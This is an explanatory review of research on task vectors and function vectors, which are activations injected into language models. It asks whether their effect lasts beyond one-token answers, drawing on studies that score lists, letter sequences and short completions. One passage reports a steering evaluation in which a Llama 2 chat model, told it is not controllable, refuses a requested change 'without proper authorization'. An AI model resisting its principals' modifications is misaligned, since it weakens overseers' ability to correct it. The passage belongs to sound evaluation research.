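# Do task vectors work for multi-token and long-form generation?

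## What is a task vector, and where is it injected?

A task vector is a list of a few thousand numbers that researchers copy out of a language model while it reads worked examples of a task. They then insert it into the same model while it reads a new question with no examples, and the model often does the task anyway. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) independently reported versions of this effect. Both papers tested mostly one-word answers. Whether the effect lasts through a list of words, a translated sentence or a page of prose depends partly on how these models generate text and where the vector is inserted.

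### How a language model writes

These models are decoder-only transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A five-word answer therefore takes at least five runs, and anything meant to influence the fifth word must still be present in some form when the model generates that word.

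Inside, the model is a stack of layers: 28 of them in GPT-J, an open model that both groups used, and 80 in the largest Llama 2. At each token position the model carries a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only by taking input from it and adding results back. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the stream at the last token after layer ℓ is

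h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj

where m_ℓ is the output of the layer's feed-forward network and a_ℓj the output of its j-th attention head. Since the stream is a plain sum, an experimenter can add one more term to it, and the layers above will take that term in with the rest. What one layer has written also stays in the stream, Elhage and colleagues point out, unless a later layer actively removes it.

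The feed-forward network treats each position separately. Only the attention heads move information from one position to another. At every position a head computes three vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, give the head's output at position t in its standard form,

o_t = Σ_(j≤t) α_tj v_j

a weighted average of the values v_j at that position and all earlier ones. The weights α_tj sum to one, and each is larger the better the query at t matches the key at j. The restriction j ≤ t means that a token can draw on what precedes it and never on what follows.

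Later tokens cannot affect earlier positions, so a token's keys and values stay fixed once the model has processed it, and software can store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) divides the work into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and saves the keys and values of every layer. During decoding, each step processes only the newest token, adds its key and value to the cache, and applies its query to everything stored there. Changing the residual stream at a prompt position therefore alters the keys and values that higher layers compute at that position, and the altered entries remain in the cache for the rest of the answer.

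### Learning from a prompt

A capable model given the text "happy → sad, hot → cold, tall →" will probably continue with "short", without being told to produce antonyms and without any change to its weights. Picking up a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning (ICL). In the zero-shot condition, the prompt has no examples, only "tall →", so little in it favors "short" over any other continuation.

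The model makes its prediction at the last token of the prompt, here the arrow. Attention must have carried information about the examples to that position by the upper layers. If the model condenses "give the opposite" into a reusable form anywhere, the final arrow is a natural place to look for it.

### Two ways to build the vector

Hendel and colleagues tried to split the model's work into a stage that turns the examples S into a vector θ and a stage that applies θ to the query x. They wanted T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where T is the whole model and θ depends only on S. An ordinary run does not cleanly separate these stages, because the state at the arrow depends on both the query and the examples, and the upper layers can still attend to the examples directly.

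Their procedure prevents both leaks. They first run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "happy → sad, hot → cold, loud →", and copy the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. That copy is the task vector. (They also tried keeping the real query and blocking attention to it, which worked poorly.) Then they run the model on the bare prompt "tall →" and, at layer L, replace the residual stream at the arrow with the task vector. The remaining layers can still get "tall" from the position before the arrow, but the examples are gone and can affect the answer only through the vector. They chose L by trying different layers on a development set, where accuracy in every model peaked at a similar intermediate depth.

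Todd and colleagues build their version, the function vector, out of attention heads, on the ground that heads are the components that carry information between positions. For each task they take 100 prompts of ten examples each and average what every head outputs at the final token. Call this average ā_ℓj. Next they need to know which heads matter. They shuffle the answers within a prompt so that the examples no longer follow any rule, run the model on this spoiled prompt p̃, and replace the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts. The gain in the probability of the correct answer y is the head's causal indirect effect:

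CIE(a_ℓj) = f(p̃ | a_ℓj := ā_ℓj)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Averaged over prompts and tasks, this number gives a ranking, and the group keeps the top few heads: 10 of the 448 in GPT-J, 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2. The function vector for task t is the sum of their average outputs,

v_t = Σ ā_ℓj

taken over the chosen heads. One set of heads serves all the tasks, and only the averages differ from task to task. To use the vector, the experimenters add it to the residual stream at the last prompt token, so that h_ℓ becomes h_ℓ + v_t, at a layer about a third of the way up the stack (layer 9 in GPT-J).

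The chosen heads are in different layers, but the sum of their average outputs is added at a single layer, which looks arbitrary. Todd and colleagues defend this step by noting that neighbouring layers share the vector space of the residual stream. When they instead added each head's average at its own layer, GPT-J usually reached the same peak accuracy, although it did somewhat worse on English–French translation and somewhat better on past tenses.

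They also tried a simpler vector, similar to Hendel's, which they made by averaging the whole residual stream at the last token and then added to the existing state. On six word tasks, counting only questions that the model gets right with ten examples, GPT-J scored 5.5 per cent without either vector, 9.5 per cent with this average and 57.5 per cent with the function vector. The average's low score doesn't show that Hendel's vector would do poorly, because Hendel's replaces the existing state and is injected at a layer picked by search. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) mainly used Hendel's method and found consistent results when they repeated their analysis with function vectors.

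*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) notes that in-context vectors come from pairs of texts, such as a toxic and a neutral wording of one sentence, and act on every layer. "Steering vector" is the broader term for anything researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and it need not involve worked examples. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Panickssery and colleagues averaged such differences over many pairs of multiple-choice answers.

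"Task vector" also has an older meaning. Ilharco and colleagues coined the term in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) for a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused the name for activation vectors, but the older sense is still current, for instance in *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025). Adding the older kind of vector changes the model itself, whereas an activation vector leaves the weights unchanged and affects only the run that receives it, which raises the question of how long its effect lasts.

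### The choices every experiment makes

An experimenter who has a task vector still has to decide whether to add it to the model's activations or replace them with it, at which layer and token positions, how strongly, and on which generation steps (the injection schedule). The early papers differ on nearly all of these choices.

| Work | Operation | Layer | Positions | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
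| Hendel and colleagues | overwrite | intermediate, chosen by search | last prompt token | nothing to set |
| Todd and colleagues, zero-shot tests | add | about a third of the way up | last prompt token | as extracted |
| Todd and colleagues, natural-text tests | add | same | last prompt token and every later token | as extracted |
| Turner and colleagues | add | chosen by search | some positions in the prompt | coefficient, typically below 15 |
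| Panickssery and colleagues | add | 13 of 32 in the smaller Llama 2 | every token after the prompt | multiplier within a limited range |

Overwriting the existing state ensures that the vector dominates its position, but discards whatever the lower layers had computed there. Li and colleagues suspect that this loss is why two tasks were hard to transfer, counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. But adding function vectors did not work on those tasks either, so overwriting cannot be the whole problem. Addition preserves the existing state, but requires choosing how strongly to scale the vector. Panickssery and colleagues restricted the range of multipliers because large ones reduced the quality of open-ended text, which a one-word test would hardly reveal.

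Studies broadly agree that injection works best somewhere before or around the middle layer. Todd and colleagues found that the effect of a function vector falls sharply about two thirds of the way through the layers and is near zero in the last ones. They infer that the vector triggers a computation in later layers rather than containing the answer itself, so injecting it too late leaves too few layers to complete that computation.

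The effect of a task vector depends heavily on the token it is taken from. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer, and took vectors from several of these formatting tokens. Vectors from the colon just before the answer restored the task. Vectors from the "Q", the colon after it, the "A" and the line break before the "A" did almost nothing on most tasks, although a simple linear classifier could identify the task from the activations at any of those tokens. Activations at a given position can therefore identify the task without being able to make the model perform it elsewhere. This is a reason for caution about long answers, because most positions in them are very different from the colon before the first word.

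Schedules vary even more. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024) computes a separate vector for each generation step and adds it at that step. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steers a random fraction of the tokens, and reports that the best strength rises as the fraction falls. The best strength therefore depends on the schedule, so comparing two schedules at one fixed strength may only show that the strength suited one of them. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found that prompting affects some tokens strongly and others barely, so steering every token equally does not imitate a prompt.

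### Two meanings of "does it last?"

Suppose experimenters inject an English–French vector and the model continues writing French for a whole sentence. If they injected the vector only once, at the end of the prompt, this shows that the task persists after the injection. But if they added it again at every step, the sentence shows only that the vector keeps working while it is repeatedly added.

Todd and colleagues offer a case of this kind. They gave GPT-J the opening "The word 'link' can be understood as a synonym for", and with the function vector added, it supplied "lien" and continued in French. They took this as a sign that the vector had captured more than word-for-word translation, which seems fair. In these natural-text tests, however, they added the vector at the last prompt token and every token after it, so the example addresses only the second question. The same paper's zero-shot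 tests inject at the last prompt token only. Li and colleagues address the first question directly by overwriting one colon and scoring each word that follows. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, address it for steering vectors in general. They ask whether a brief intervention at the start can guide the rest of a text, and find that steering a single token often preserves more of the model's other abilities than steering throughout, with comparable control.

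Testing a task vector with a single injection doesn't show whether it would work when injected at every step, or vice versa. A vector whose influence fades after a word might work if injected again at each step. Another might need only one injection and ruin the text if injected repeatedly, because its effect builds up or is applied where it doesn't fit. Overwriting at every step looks especially awkward, since it would keep replacing the newest token's state with the state of an arrow token from another prompt. Experiments that steer throughout an answer generally add the vector to the existing state instead.

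With a key-value cache, a single injection ends after prefill, but the altered keys and values stay in the cache, where later tokens can attend to them. Software without a cache recomputes the whole sequence for each new token, so it must repeat the injection at the same prompt position each time to get the same result. In both cases, the injection is "single" because it modifies one position in the prompt and adds nothing at the positions of generated tokens.

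## What did the first experiments measure, and what did they leave out?

Both 2023 papers aimed to explain how in-context learning works, and short answers are convenient for that purpose. The model produces a one-token answer in a single run, and a program can mark it right or wrong. The results were strong, but nearly all of them concern the first token of an answer.

### Eighteen tasks with one-token answers

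Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks on seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The tasks involved manipulating letters, translating single words, changing the form of a word and recalling facts. Every answer was one token long, a limit the group chose "for simplicity". They measured accuracy in three conditions: the query alone, the query with the task vector, and the query with worked examples before it. On average, the task vector kept 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the models reached with examples, while the models scored 10 to 20 per cent on the query alone.

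The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, an open model from Meta, gives a fair picture of the spread between tasks (accuracies in per cent):

| Task | Query alone | Task vector | Examples in prompt | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter of the alphabet | 31 | 100 | 94 | 110 |
| Previous letter | 5 | 34 | 50 | 64 |
| Last item of a list | 7 | 70 | 92 | 74 |
| Country to capital | 17 | 84 | 86 | 97 |
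| Antonym | 19 | 74 | 80 | 90 |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 100 | 98 | 102 |
| English to French | 15 | 70 | 84 | 80 |
| French to English | 25 | 54 | 72 | 62 |
| Mean of all 18 tasks | 15 | 79 | 87 | 90 |

The last column is the share of the ICL gain recovered:

(task-vector score − zero-shot score) / (ICL score − zero-shot score)

Subtracting the zero-shot score matters because the model can already do some tasks without examples or a task vector. This LLaMA picks out the first letter of a list 77 per cent of the time zero-shot, so its perfect score with the vector is a gain of only 23 percentage points.

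The averages also hide some failures. The smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, translated English words into Spanish with 76 per cent accuracy when given examples, 26 per cent with the vector, and 10 per cent with the query alone, so the vector recovered only about a quarter of the gain from examples. From Spanish to English, it recovered about nine tenths. All of these answers were single tokens, so length cannot explain the difference.

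In another test, Hendel and colleagues left the examples of one task in the prompt and injected the vector of a different one. When the examples called for the last item of a list and the vector was for the first, the model gave the first item 78 per cent of the time. With two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77 and 95 per cent of the time. At the first token, the model therefore usually followed the vector even though it could still attend to the examples. In a longer answer, the later tokens could attend to the examples too, and the model might return to the original task, which a one-token test cannot detect. The group listed multi-token outputs and arithmetic reasoning among the things they had not studied.

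### Function vectors and the questions that counted

Todd and colleagues assembled more than 40 tasks and reported six in most detail: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, English–French translation, past tenses and plurals. On these six, the function vector raised average zero-shot accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J, from 6.7 to 57.1 per cent in GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in the largest Llama 2 (70 billion). On 34 further tasks, GPT-J scored 46.1 per cent with the vector and the largest Llama 2 scored 74.2 per cent.

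These percentages cover only queries that the model already answered correctly with ten examples, so in-context learning scores 100 per cent by construction. On that basis, the vectors recovered (57.5 − 5.5) / (100 − 5.5), or 55 per cent, of the gain from in-context learning in GPT-J, and 82 per cent in the largest Llama 2. The filter does not seem to have inflated the vectors' scores much. When Todd and colleagues removed it for GPT-J, accuracy dropped only slightly, and only on a few tasks.

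Function vectors did worse on tasks in which the model had to pick the last word of a list and then transform it. These scores include every query. When asked for the past tense of the last verb, GPT-J scored 89 per cent with ten examples and 18 per cent with the function vector. When asked for the French translation of the last word, the largest Llama 2 scored 84 per cent with examples and 13 per cent with the vector. The answers are still one word long, but the tasks have two steps, and the vector evidently captures much less of these tasks. Long answers often come with harder tasks, so low scores on them may have more than one cause.

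### Scoring a word by its first token

Hendel and colleagues avoided multi-token answers. Todd and colleagues allowed them in most tasks (their antonym pairs are all single tokens), but checked only whether the model ranked the correct answer's first token highest.

Scoring only the first token takes little compute, since each question needs just one run of the model, and it avoids deciding where an answer ends. It is probably harmless when the answer is a short, distinctive word, but it can also give credit for wrong answers. If the task is to name the capital of El Salvador and the model's tokenizer makes "San" a single token, a model about to write "San José", the capital of Costa Rica, gets the same score as one about to write "San Salvador". The method can also reject a right answer because the model put an article or a quotation mark before it.

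For long answers, the first problem is much more serious than the second. The first token of a French sentence may be "Le" or "Il", which shows that the model has switched to French but shows almost nothing about whether it will translate the sentence correctly. First-token accuracy is only an upper limit on how often the whole answer matches the reference, because a match requires every later token to be correct too.

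### Five tokens of ordinary text

Of the experiments in the two papers, one by Todd and colleagues came closest to testing longer output. They put a query word into an unfinished sentence, such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", and had GPT-J generate five more tokens, adding the function vector at every step. A program then searched those tokens for the correct answer.

Across five such sentences, the right antonym appeared in 46 to 68 per cent of completions with the vector and at most 2.7 per cent without it. The low figure without the vector is unsurprising, since most of the sentences call for a meaning and one calls for a synonym. On the other tasks, the rates with the vector were 76 to 98 per cent for capitalisation, 19 to 51 for French translation and 16 to 67 for past tenses. For capitals, the group used three other sentences and allowed ten tokens. The capital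 appeared in 57 to 72 per cent of completions with the vector and 4 to 23 per cent without it. The highest figure without the vector came from "If you ever travel to x, you have to visit", which a capital would naturally complete.

This test is better than first-token scoring in one respect, because it requires the complete word and not just a correct opening fragment. On four of the five sentences, French translation scored between 42 and 51 per cent, close to the 45 per cent that the group reports for first tokens in a bare prompt. First-token scoring therefore probably did not inflate the single-word results by much, though the comparison is loose because the two tests use different prompts and injection schedules. However, the search ignores everything except the target word. A completion that contains "divorce" and then becomes nonsense counts as a success, and so does one that reaches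 the word after three irrelevant tokens.

The printed samples show some of what the score leaves out. The English–French vector came from pairs of single words, yet it sometimes led GPT-J to translate the whole sentence around the word. The clearest case is the "link" example in the previous section, where the model wrote "lien" and then restated the prompt's sentence in French. In another sample, the prompt described coming across "knight" in a book and looking it up. GPT-J supplied "chevalier", then continued in French on a new line but lost the prompt's meaning, writing that it was reading a book "and it is a knight", with a misplaced accent. But after translating "readers" as "lecteurs", the model went back to English on the next line.

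The English–Spanish vector produced phrases that mixed the two languages, such as "When I pense sobre". With the vector for capitals, GPT-J correctly named Castries as the city to visit in Saint Lucia, then wrote "It is a very beautiful city" twice in a row. Models of GPT-J's generation also repeat themselves without any injection, so the vector may not have caused the repetition. Todd and colleagues offered these samples as illustrations and did not count how often such outputs occurred, so they give no success rate for whole sentences.

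### From one token to twenty

It is tempting to estimate the missing numbers from the one-token results. The probability that an answer of n tokens is entirely correct is

P(all correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

where p₁ is the probability that the first token is right and each later p_i is the probability that token i is right given that all the earlier ones were. If every factor is 0.9, ten tokens give 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and twenty give 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. To get nine out of ten twenty-token answers entirely right, the model would need about 99.5 per cent accuracy on each token. By this estimate a vector that looks excellent on single tokens would be nearly useless for a sentence.

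The formula is exact, but setting every factor to the accuracy measured on first tokens wrongly treats the tokens as independent. Once a model has written "Buenos" as the capital of Argentina, "Aires" is almost certain. If "Buenos" has probability 0.9 and "Aires" has probability 0.99 after "Buenos", the pair is right 89 per cent of the time, whereas using 0.9 for both would predict 81 per cent. In a longer answer, spelling, grammar and fixed phrases determine many tokens once the few less predictable ones are in place. The model also uses its own earlier words as input, so after three words of French it is likely to continue in French even if the vector no longer has any influence.

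Dependence between errors can also make answers worse. Each token a model generates depends on the ones before it, so one early error can make the rest of the answer wrong. Suppose that in a twenty-token answer, each token is right with probability 0.9 until the first error, and every token after that is wrong. The chance of a perfect answer is 0.12, the same as if errors were independent, but the expected number of correct tokens is 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁰, or about 7.9, instead of 18. The expected exact-match score is the same in both cases, although a reader would find the answer with independent errors slightly flawed and the other mostly wrong.

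Even the accuracy at every position would not show how many whole answers are correct. If each of ten tokens is right in 90 per cent of answers, the exact-match score is 90 per cent when all the errors fall in the same tenth of the answers, but zero when each answer contains exactly one error. The only way to find out is to measure the output after the first token, either by scoring each word of a list separately or, for whole translations, by using scores that give partial credit and allow for more than one acceptable wording.

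### The same test on 36 models

The next large study, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), extended the first experiments to as many as 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using 11 of the original kinds of word task. It compared Hendel's task vectors and Todd's function vectors with five examples in the prompt. Like the earlier studies, it scored only the most probable next token, so it did not test longer answers.

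To find good settings, they tried both kinds of vector at every layer. For function vectors, they also varied the number of attention heads from 2 to 1,024 and the strength from half to 64 times the original. The table gives the percentage of model–task combinations in which the best setting reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Fraction of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default heads and strength | Function vector, full search | Task vector (Hendel) |
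|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47 | 76 | 69 |
| 0.75 | 37 | 68 | 54 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 52 | 35 |
| 1.00 | 12 | 28 | 16 |

With the default settings, function vectors came within a tenth of in-context learning in only a fifth of the cases. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are generous, because they count only the best result for each combination. They also divide by the five-example score without first subtracting the zero-shot score, so if a model does half as well without examples, a function vector that has no effect can still reach the first threshold.

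Da Silva and colleagues report that several model families showed no improvement, or even a decline, after extensive tuning. That statement covers both kinds of vector and a third method, DoLa, which compares the predictions of early and late layers to favour factual answers. It therefore does not mean that both kinds of vector failed throughout those families. Hendel's task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models of at least 13 billion parameters in which the group tested them. Da Silva and colleagues note that function vectors did especially badly in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Translation out of English was weak in many models, as it had been in Hendel's Pythia results. Models further trained to follow instructions responded better to function vectors than their base versions did, but worse to task vectors.

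Some of the original choices are also specific to the original models. On the capitals task, GPT-J came close to its best accuracy with a function vector built from two attention heads. Mistral 7B needed 128 heads before the vector had any effect and kept improving up to 512, half of its heads. The group found no clear pattern in the models' architectures to explain the difference. A failure on long answers in one model is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter first checks that the vector works on single tokens in that model.

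### The case for scoring open-ended text

Other researchers had begun to question the short tests. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) classes the results of both 2023 papers as demonstrations in "constrained settings" and contrasts them with more thorough evaluations that found notable limitations. In one of these, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should evaluate steering on open-ended text, account for the probabilities behind the words the model produces, make scores comparable across behaviours, and compare them with the model's behaviour before steering.

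Their main example uses a steering vector of Panickssery's kind, meant to make a Llama 2 chat model accept changes to its programming. The system prompt told the model that it was not controllable. When the user asked it to authorise a more formal tone and offered two lettered options, the steered model chose "Yes". With the same vector but no options, it answered that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization". This is one question with one sampled answer in each format, so it shows only that the two formats can disagree. That should still worry anyone relying on one-token tests, because choosing a letter is a one-token answer.

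In a second example, Pres and colleagues steered the same model towards short-term thinking and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. It wrote that it would take the "latter option", but at the deciding token "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39. Without steering, none of the model's ten most likely tokens favoured the short term. The task-vector studies scored only the top token, which would miss an effect of this size, or count it as a complete success if "immediate" were very slightly more likely than "latter".

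Their proposed test pairs 50 open-ended prompts for each behaviour with ready-made continuations, some showing the behaviour and some its opposite. It then measures how steering changes the likelihood of each kind separately, whereas a single accuracy figure would combine the two effects. The short-term vector, for instance, made both the unwanted and the wanted continuations less likely.

The method still falls short of scoring long answers. GPT-4 wrote the continuations, and Pres and colleagues concede that these may be unlike anything Llama 2 would write, so the method only partly meets their own first requirement. Because it scores finished texts, the steered model never has to continue from its own mistakes. All their vectors also target behaviours such as truthfulness, which a text can show to varying degrees, whereas a translation or a list of antonyms needs particular words in particular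 places.

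## Does one injected vector still govern the second, third and fifth word?

Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used lists of words to test how far into an answer a single injected vector works. Such lists are longer than one-token answers but almost as easy to score, since each position has one expected word. Across a range of tasks, the vector's effect weakened from one word to the next. When successive words required different tasks, it worked only for the first.

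### Thirty tasks, marked word by word

The group tested Google's open Gemma 3 models at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests on Alibaba's Qwen3 at 4, 8 and 14 billion. They followed Hendel's method, taking each vector from the last colon of a prompt with eight examples and using it to overwrite the vector at the last colon of a prompt with none. For each model and task, they chose the best layer on 50 questions and used it for the rest, more than 450 in most tasks. They added nothing at the generated tokens, so any effect on the third word must come from that one colon, directly or through the words the model has already written.

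The tasks comprised 14 with short answers, mostly borrowed from the 2023 papers, 10 with longer answers and 6 that mixed different tasks in one answer. These examples are typical:

| Group | Task | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Capital of a country | Germany | Berlin |
| Longer | Three antonyms | fall, everybody, intact | rise, nobody, broken |
| Longer | First, middle and last of five | dolphin, beyond, curtain, pillow, intuitive | dolphin, curtain, intuitive |
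| Longer | Reverse five words | she, honest, out, test, frog | frog, test, out, honest, she |
| Longer | Move the first word to the end | piano, cougar, jackfruit | cougar, jackfruit, piano |
| Mixed | Antonym, then company | opponent, iDisk | ally, Apple |
| Mixed | Antonym, capital, French | upper, Greece, artists | lower, Athens, artistes |

A program compared each output unit (usually a word, occasionally a phrase such as the name of a capital) with the reference and counted only exact matches. The score for a task is the mean over its units, so it doesn't show which units the model got right. A score of 50 per cent on "antonym, then company" could come from a model that gets each unit right half the time, or from one that always gets the antonym and never the company.

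To separate these cases, Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy at each position in the answer, using only questions that the model answered entirely correctly when given eight examples, much as Todd and colleagues had done. If accuracy with the vector drops at the third word, it can't be because that word was too hard for the model. Exact matching rejects good synonyms, so the scores for antonyms and translations are somewhat too low, but there is no obvious reason it would reject more at the third word than at the first.

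A zero for the second word is still ambiguous, because a model gets it whether it writes "rise" and stops or writes "rise, intact". In the first case the vector has failed to convey that the answer has three parts, and in the second, what to do with them.

### Three patterns of decline

The sharpest drop within the longer tasks came when the model had to choose the first, middle and last of five words. The injection supported only the first word. Even that success may owe little to the vector, because a model without examples often begins by copying the question, as LLaMA's zero-shot score on lists of letters suggested in Hendel's tests. Li and colleagues also had some success at choosing the first of five words with vectors from formatting tokens, though these vectors did nothing for most other tasks. That is what one would expect if the model was partly copying. In some later tests, they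 excluded questions whose answer was the first word.

When the task involved the whole list, as in giving three antonyms or reversing the list, the effect lasted longer, though it still tended to weaken. Once the model has written "rise" in answer to "fall", its own output contains an example of an antonym, so it no longer depends on the injection alone. Moving the first word to the end is even easier after the first step, because once the model has written "cougar", it can copy from the question until the last word. These tasks therefore show only roughly how much influence the vector itself retains.

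The mixed chains provide no such help, because an antonym in first place doesn't indicate that a company should come next. In every model, the vector from the last colon restored performance well on the first subtask but not on the later ones. Given "opponent, iDisk", the model can produce "ally" but not "Apple", although it produced both when given the examples.

### Minimal task scope

Li and colleagues conclude that a transferable vector tends to cover a minimal "task scope", the smallest piece of the task that makes sense on its own. On this account, the state at the colon before the answer contains what the model needs to produce the antonym. The model computes what it needs for the company name later, while processing the tokens in between. They call this "just-in-time" computation. Injecting the colon's state into a bare prompt reproduces only the first step, because the later states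 depend on examples that the bare prompt lacks.

They also describe the restored task as fading over the answer, which is a different idea from scope. If the effect faded with distance, a twelve-part answer would fare worse than a two-part one, whatever the parts were. If scope matters instead, a long answer to one uniform task could succeed while a two-word chain fails.

An experiment on commas bears on this directly. In the mixed tasks a comma comes just before the second answer, so it occupies the place that the colon has for the first. Li and colleagues took vectors from the colon and from the matching comma in prompts with eight examples, and injected each at the comma in an answer the model was writing without examples. Accuracies are in per cent, averaged over tasks:

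| Model | Next answer, colon vector | Next answer, comma vector | Any later answers, comma vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4 | 45.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4 | 29.5 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3 | 41.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3 | 19.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1 | 29.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4 | 24.8 | 1.6 |

The comma vector restored a fifth to almost a half of the next answers and practically none of the ones after that. So the comma does carry transferable information for the second subtask, but that information also covers only one answer. This fits the idea of scope well and suggests that a chain would need a separate vector for each part. The comma vectors still did worse than vectors for the same tasks tested alone, and Li and colleagues suspect that the full representation of a later subtask is spread over the colon and the comma.

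The near-zero scores for the colon vector are harder to interpret. If that vector contains the instruction "give the antonym", injecting it before the second word should make the model look for an antonym of "iDisk", and the program would mark the result wrong. The result would also be marked wrong if the vector had no effect at a comma. A test on three antonyms, where the same instruction applies to every word, would distinguish these possibilities, but the published comparison covers only the mixed tasks.

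### Twelve letters from one vector

A later study gives better evidence against simple fading. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested task vectors and function vectors on random sequences of 5 to 12 letters. The model had to capitalize the letters, reverse their order, or delete every letter that had already appeared. The table gives the percentage of 128 answers that were correct. Without examples or a vector, all four models scored zero on all three tasks.

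| Task | Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper case | Task vector | 92 | 95 | 87 | 88 |
| | Function vector | 95 | 98 | 94 | 51 |
| | Eight examples | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse | Task vector | 2 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| | Function vector | 0 | 21 | 2 | 6 |
| | Eight examples | 44 | 67 | 22 | 48 |
| Delete repeats | Task vector | 0 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
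| | Function vector | 16 | 57 | 2 | 2 |
| | Eight examples | 24 | 77 | 34 | 38 |

With one task vector, the model got about nine in ten upper-case answers right, even though every answer had at least five letters. An effect that always died out after a word or two could not produce this result. But upper case is a very favourable case, because the model copies the letters in the order it finds them. Once it has written "E D G", it can tell from the text alone how to continue, so the vector has to start the pattern but the model's own output can maintain it.

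Task vectors did far worse at reversal here than in Li's tests, where the effect partly lasted. Li and colleagues gave credit for each correct word in a list of three or five, whereas Xiong and colleagues marked a whole answer wrong if one letter was misplaced. The letters also repeat, so a model that has lost its place can't easily find it again from the last letter it wrote. In-context learning got only 22 to 67 per cent of these answers right, but the task vectors still recovered at most about a seventh of its gain.

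Whether a vector will work therefore depends less on the number of output units than on what the model must do to produce the next one. One injection may be enough for a dozen units if the model can produce each by repeating what it has just done, but the second unit may fail if the model needs a new instruction or has to keep track of its place in the input.

### Task identity without transfer

Linear classifiers can identify a task even at tokens whose vectors don't restore it, so the vector's failure on later words may not be because the information about them is missing. At a middle layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, Li and colleagues correctly identified which of eleven short tasks the model was doing for 94 to almost 100 per cent of held-out activations at each of five formatting tokens, compared with 9 per cent for guessing.

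Part of that success could come from vocabulary. A classifier that detects country names could identify the capitals task from a prompt full of them, even if the model hadn't represented "give the capital". Tasks that choose, reverse or shift words from a common pool are a better test, because only the operation differs. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the formatting tokens other than the last colon and tested them on the last colon in different prompts. The classifiers identified list operations 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing among those tasks, and identified all the other tasks perfectly. Since the classifiers worked on a token they weren't trained on, the activations must mark the task in a similar way at the last colon and at the other formatting tokens.

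The directions that identify a task seem to differ partly from those that make the model perform it. The group found the 20 directions along which the transferable vectors vary most, and measured how much of each classifier's direction lay within them. The share was 40 to 60 per cent for the simple tasks and some others, but only 10 to 25 per cent for most list operations. When they kept only those 20 directions, the classifiers' accuracy on list operations fell from 75 to 35 per cent. So the tasks in which a single injection had the most trouble conveying every step are often ones that classifiers identify largely from directions outside these 20. This is a correlation, and the experiment did not test whether injecting the missing directions would help.

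The mixed chain shows this most clearly. The classifiers identified "antonym, then company" perfectly at the last colon, and the vector for an antonym alone is similar to the vector for an antonym that begins a chain, but distinguishable from it. So the state at the colon depends on what follows the antonym, yet injecting it produces the antonym but not the company. Product names in the examples may explain some of the difference between states, but either way, a classifier's success is no evidence that an injection will produce the later words.

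The contrast between tokens is weaker than the first tests suggested. In those tests, the group injected each vector at the token it came from, so a vector from the colon after "Q" went to the colon after "Q". When they injected that vector at the last colon, it partly restored performance on some tasks. In the Qwen3 models, the vector from the last colon also worked on some tasks when they injected it at other formatting tokens. Some of the original failures therefore occurred because of where the group injected the vector, not because it lacked usable information. Success still varied considerably by task and model.

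### One-word answers that did not transfer

The vectors also transferred poorly in both model families when the task was to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words, even though the answer is a single word, such as "two". In Gemma, extra examples improved the model's own counting but not its vectors, whereas on most short tasks both improved together. In Qwen3, even vectors taken after 32 examples recovered at most half of the accuracy that the model reached with those examples in the prompt.

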